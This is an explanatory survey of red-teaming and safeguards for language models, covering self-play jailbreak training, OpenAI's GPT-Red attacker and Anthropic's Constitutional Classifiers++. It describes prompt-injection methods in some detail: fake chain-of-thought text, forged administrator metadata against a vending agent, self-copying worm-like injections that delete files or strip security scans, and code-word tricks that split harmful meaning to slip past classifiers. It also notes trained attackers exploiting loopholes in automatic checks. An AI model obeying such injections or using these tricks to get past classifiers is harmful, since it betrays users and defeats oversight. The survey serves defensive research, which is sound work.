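PIPETTE collects its attacks against an agent that stays fixed while the attacker learns. In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its task. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker has to find another to earn a reward, which gives the defender a new attack to learn from.

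### Self-play as a zero-sum game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat jailbreaking as a two-player game. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it:

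$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\min_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. It resembles the min-max problem of adversarial training, but a trained policy searches for the attacks.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches one, the defender scores at least 0 on every prompt. They assume that a bare refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender can therefore guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything, so its average score in equilibrium cannot be negative. If any prompt gave a score below this average, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

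The guarantee depends on the judge, since a harmful reply that the judge scores at 0.5 counts as safe. When replies are random, the guarantee covers only the average score. A defender with equal chances of scoring 1 and −1 on some prompt would still meet the condition.

A bigger problem is that the attacker in the proof can switch to any prompt, while a real attacker policy can use only the attacks it has learned to write. If training stabilises because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, the defender may still be vulnerable. Liu and colleagues accept that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach, and use the theorem as a reason to train both sides together.

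In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites requests, trying to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. In each role, the model can reason privately before it writes the text that the other role sees. A judge then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender's main rewards are as follows, and the attacker gets the opposite.

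| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The harmless prompts discourage the defender from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also added rewards for keeping to the required format and staying faithful to the original request, and trained the model on ordinary conversations.

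They report that self-play improved robustness on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak benchmark, by 65.5% compared with training on fixed attacks. The self-play attacks were also 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and that attacker ended up repeating a few patterns. But they measured variety with sentence embeddings, which can differ when only the wording of an attack has changed and not its strategy, so the variety result is weaker evidence that self-play prevents mode collapse.

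### How GPT-Red trains

In 2025, OpenAI was already using attackers trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the agent built into its Atlas browser, as its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. That December, Fortune's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reported the company's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

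GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, uses self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make slides from some market reports. When the agent opens one, the training program pauses the agent and shows GPT-Red the user's message, the report and a goal, such as getting the agent to send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red edits the report, tests drafts on the agent and submits a final version. If automatic checks find that a real attacker could not have made that edit, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent continues with the edited report. GPT-Red earns a reward if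 the password leaves the system, and the agent earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the slides. Both models then learn from the result.

This game is not always zero-sum. If the agent ignores the injection but never finishes the slides, neither side succeeds. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore does not directly apply to GPT-Red.

GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and never the file where users keep their own instructions for the agent. It has black-box access to the defender, but it often receives token probabilities and sometimes the agent's whole run, including its reasoning. Most real attackers would have less information.

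Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker broke more tasks when it could read the defender's reply to each query before trying again than when it made the same number of independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write programs that send many variations at once. In one task it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

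### The range of tasks

Most of the training environments are tasks OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills, with a place added for GPT-Red to insert an attack. They include web browsing, email, calendars, calls to outside programs and coding. In some, GPT-Red has to deliver its attack as a picture. For one of these, it produced a realistic coffee receipt with a malicious web address printed on it.

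Wallace and colleagues also trained on what they call direct prompt injections, in which an attacker uses a user's or developer's message to try to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a developer might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker, writing as the user, tries to extract it. A program can check the outcome of many of these tasks.

These checks sometimes reward attacks that reveal no real weakness. In one task, the developer had banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted that reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

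For jailbreaks, the score measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker could raise this score by supplying harmful text and asking the model to translate it. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks because the user would learn nothing substantially new from the reply.

### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow range of strategies. Wallace and colleagues then trained one attacker against nine defenders that resisted different kinds of attack. Many attacks that succeeded against one defender failed when replayed on the other eight, so the attacker seems to have learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The defenders were not being trained during this experiment, so the variety came from the differences between them rather than from self-play.

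Other experiments support training both sides together. Wallace and colleagues compared a self-play attacker with two attackers that did not learn, one of which could test its drafts on the defender. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The attacker also kept its old skills, since later versions were generally better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others.

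He and colleagues had worried that a new attacker would succeed too rarely against a hardened agent to learn from it. A mixed group of defenders probably helps, because the attacker can still sometimes succeed against the weaker ones, as RL-Hammer did against its weak target.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training on older models, up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. This last stage was ordinary adversarial training, because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks but GPT-Red was no longer learning. OpenAI had already trained several earlier models this way, using weaker versions of GPT-Red.

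OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), explains that keeping it separate from deployed models keeps its malicious skills away from real attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, summed up the reason by saying that it "works too well to release". The decision is understandable, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating OpenAI's tests or using GPT-Red to test other companies' agents.

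### How good an attacker is it?

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human attackers uses an arena from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues later described. Contestants wrote injections for a set of agent tasks. OpenAI built a replica of the arena, removed the human injections and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

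Much of the gap seems to come from being able to test attacks on the target model. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants without testing its attack, and much better once it could query GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's training improved results further.

The human figure also appears to be an average over many people's attacks, so it differs from the measure in Nasr and colleagues' contest, where people beat the automated search partly because only one of several hundred had to succeed. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

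In a test on a real system, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used invented metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

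This result comes from only one system, which the simulation closely resembled. But it shows that an attacker with a good copy of an agent can prepare an attack in private and succeed on the real one, even though attacks can fail to transfer between different models. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Over three runs, both attackers made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red succeeded on more of the harder ones. The test is small, but it suggests that GPT-Red's training helps most when the obvious attacks fail.

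### How much more robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI reports large improvements, though the tests differ a great deal in difficulty.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Hardest benchmark of direct injections | Six times fewer failures than OpenAI's best production model four months earlier |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks | Under 10% succeed, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out environments | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
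| GPT-Red in the replica of the arena | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Human attacks from the arena | None succeed |
| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and domains | The model resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the injected text resembles the model's own reasoning. One example GPT-Red wrote looked like a search result, but part of it imitated the agent's notes to itself and cited a policy that did not exist. The agent treated this reasoning as its own and ran the attacker's command. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attack, and other researchers found it independently at about the same time.

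On the paper's benchmark for this attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. This is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed a serious weakness it knew about, but it is less informative about weaknesses that GPT-Red did not find.

The "six times fewer" figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would have very different consequences for a user.

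GPT-5.6 does worst on the held-out tests in the last row of the table. For one test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, they held back whole datasets, along with all the coding tasks. Some apparent failures come from errors in the labels or scoring, so no model could reach 100% on every test. Even so, the results suggest that strong attacks in unfamiliar settings still work far more often than 0.05% of the time.

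According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, and tests of whether it refuses legitimate requests suggest that it became better at resisting attacks, not just more likely to refuse.

### What a rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% success rate is an average per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 10,000. An attacker who can automate the messages could easily send that many, unless the provider noticed and blocked the account.

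The true risk would be lower if the successes came from a few vulnerable environments, and higher if the attacker learned from failures. Each GPT-Red attempt may also include several practice queries, which would make a 0.05% success rate more impressive than the same rate for single messages.

The figure also covers only direct injections. The rate for indirect injections in the arena was just under 4%. At 4% per attempt, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards in its deployed products, so real attackers should find it harder to succeed.

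### Resisting a familiar attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red in new environments, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A low attack success rate could mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or that it has learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write.

The test is still much harder than a fixed list of prompts, because GPT-Red can read GPT-5.6's replies and revise its attack. But GPT-Red has not been trained further against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues' experiment with nine defenders suggests that this matters, since attacks tailored to one model often failed on another. In Liu and colleagues' game, a defender is secure only if it withstands the attacker's best response, and an attacker trained on older models has had little chance to learn that response.

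The human attacks from the arena do not settle the question either. They came from a different source, but contestants wrote them months before GPT-5.6 existed, so they are a static test. Meta-SecAlign also did well on static tests before trained attackers broke it.

Shilov and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.6-Luna offer some outside evidence, since the attacker trained on Luna itself reached 40%, far better than those trained on a small open model. This does not contradict OpenAI's figures, because Luna may not have had the same training as GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in OpenAI's announcement, and InjecAgent is an easy benchmark for attackers.

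OpenAI could run the same kind of test on Sol by training a new GPT-Red against it and reporting the success rate before using any of the new attacks for defence. The company plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, and says scaling up self-play has continued to reveal new attacks that break existing models.

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and jailbreaks. The results for text injections are therefore a poor guide to these other attacks. Wallace and colleagues also write that robustness "remains far from solved".

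### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI published the report "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". These injections make an agent carry out the attacker's task and also copy the injection into its own output, where another agent might read it (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI compared them to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

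According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the finding, OpenAI set this goal by adding to GPT-Red's usual goals a requirement that the injection make the model repeat the injected text somewhere others could see it. The experiment shows that a trained attacker can find working attacks of this kind, but it does not show whether models would spread them of their own accord.

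In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email and arrange a training session. The email contained instructions to write in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end of the reply, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent followed them, so its reply contained the same instructions. Other attacks did more damage. A false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file, and another injection made an agent remove a security scan from a program's build script.

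OpenAI found the first of these injections on June 27, 2026, and saw no effects outside simulated tools. In the email and file attacks, the attacker and target were both research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. A more elaborate attack, which led an agent through a chain of Slack messages, worked on GPT-5.5. Each published example shows a single agent copying an injection. To spread like a worm, the copy would have to reach a new agent and work again, perhaps on a different model with a different task. A reply to the sender might reach no new agent, but a shared file or Slack channel could expose many agents to the injection.

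Cross reports that OpenAI published the finding because this type of attack was new, but the idea was older. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, a worm made of self-replicating prompts. Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built it and tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* notes that Morris II was also a laboratory demonstration. OpenAI's work adds that an automated attacker can produce such injections for newer agents that use tools.

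OpenAI now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's training goals, and expects its future models to resist it better because they will have been trained on examples. Cross also suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files. That could slow the spread of an injection even when the model fails to recognise it, but it would not stop the injection in the email example, where the user had asked the agent for a single reply.

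## Constitutional Classifiers++: screening conversations in a deployed system

OpenAI used GPT-Red to make the model itself harder to attack. A developer can also leave the model as it is and run a separate classifier alongside it to stop harmful exchanges. Anthropic has built such classifiers since 2025 to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, at first mainly for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are larger and cover narrower subjects than the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke.

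### Training a classifier from written rules

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones include buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

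A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add ordinary harmless conversations. They fine-tune language models on all of these examples. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

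The first version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply. The reply classifier updated its score after every token and cut the reply off if the score passed a threshold. Users see a reply as the model writes it, and text they have already seen cannot be taken back, so this classifier has to predict from the first part of a reply whether the whole will be harmful.

### The first version under attack

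Sharma, Tong and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that an untrained person would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of succeeding at ten independent steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The true chance would probably be higher because real steps are not independent, and a trick that works on one question will often work on the next.

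To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. About 183 took part actively and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to deploy.

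A later system used smaller classifiers and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too small an increase to rule out chance. This system covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%.

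Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model in a week-long demo, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight levels together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

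### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past the older design by splitting the harmful meaning between the prompt and the reply. For example, a prompt might set up a private code in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones. A classifier that screens only the reply may label it harmless, and one that screens only the prompt cannot determine what the model will do with the code.

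Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in that context as the model generates it. An attacker has to disguise harmful content in a way that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot, even though both process the same text.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The attacker would therefore get worse information, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

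The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

### A cheap screen before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. If the first stage costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

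$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

For example, if the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the model itself and sends 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 50% as much, the cascade adds $1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 3.5\%$ to the model's compute. Running the second stage on all traffic would add 50%.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one only triggers a second check, which the user may never notice. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. The developer therefore sets the first threshold low and accepts a larger $f$.

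In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, and only the rest came from the cascade itself. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so it was the obvious part to replace.

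### A linear probe on the protected model

The replacement was a linear probe, which uses activations that the protected model has to compute anyway. Let $h_t$ be the list of all the model's activations at token $t$, from every layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = b + \sum_j w_j h_{t,j}.$$

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score $z$ into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and 2 means about 88%.

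A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10. The token scoring 10 would on its own give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score, −1.25, gives about 22%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is also 2, so the probe still responds to steady evidence of harm. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

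The training labels create another difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful reply often starts harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give about 50% to any opening that appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$v_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

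If a reply had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get over 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any position with a high score, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

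Constitutional Classifiers++ tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had not gone into the training data. The probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The test was static, so it did not measure how well the probe holds up against attackers who adapt to it.

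Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. Its users also lack the white-box access that researchers used to fool other activation-based detectors.

The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. It then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

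Anthropic estimates that this would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, since the second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in similar bounty programmes, with eight forbidden questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives compute relative to the older design, which had separate classifiers for prompts and replies.

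| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail. Four attacks achieved this against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one did against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

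The savings in computation are large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two were spread at random across all the attempts, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The same calculation comparing it with the two-stage cascade gives about 50%. At the older rate of four universal attacks in 695,000 attempts, we would expect about one in 198,000, with a 32% chance of seeing none.

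For the last two systems, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading rubrics, changed four of the eight questions and paid more for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than the raw comparison suggests.

Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

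### What a test for universal jailbreaks leaves out

An attack that answers five of eight questions does not even count as a high-risk vulnerability, but those five answers may be the ones a particular attacker needs. People can also combine attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues allowed for this by pooling each participant's reports, and found that nobody got more than six of the ten questions answered in full detail. They did not pool reports from different participants, though attackers might share what they find.

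The grading is imperfect too. A language model compares each answer with a rubric of expected details, and many of the best-scoring reports in the first programme exploited this method. Some participants asked vaguer questions, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details. Such answers may be of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon.

Attackers can also look for faults outside the classifiers. During the first programme, a programming error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the cause.

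The bounty programmes used fixed questions to test conversations about weapons, so they provide little evidence about prompt injection or tool-using agents. Cunningham and colleagues also do not report training an attacker policy against their final system. Other researchers have used that method to break several defences that had looked strong.

On some subjects, a single answer can do harm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that also covered cybersecurity. Claims Journal (2026) reported that external testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

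Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company retrained its classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. It has also proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A test for universal jailbreaks mainly covers how many tasks a jailbreak works on.

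### False refusals at scale

Even a very low error rate affects many people in a large service. If a classifier blocks 0.1% of legitimate exchanges, it blocks 10,000 of every 10 million. If there are also 100 real attempts to get help with a weapon and the classifier blocks 95 of them, more than 99% of the blocked exchanges are still legitimate. A block alone is therefore poor evidence that a user meant harm.

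At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the final system would block 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges. Some of these may be real attacks, since Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals across all traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different system and a small sample. The final system's rate was about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the later study, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

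An average also doesn't show how unevenly the classifier affects users. Someone who asks for recipes may never trigger it, while a chemist or biologist may trigger it every day. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary research. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the constitution in August to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, though requests in areas such as virology and toxicology were still sent to it.

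### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), does not define that standard or identify the subjects in which the classifiers fell short.

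Amodei announced another delay in the same essay, separate from the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

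A classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, because even if the same share of attacks gets through, each success may give the attacker more help. A developer can compensate by making the classifier stricter, though this causes more false refusals. Anthropic did this for biology on Fable 5, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have held the model back for weeks or months, but in November it chose to hold its new models back.
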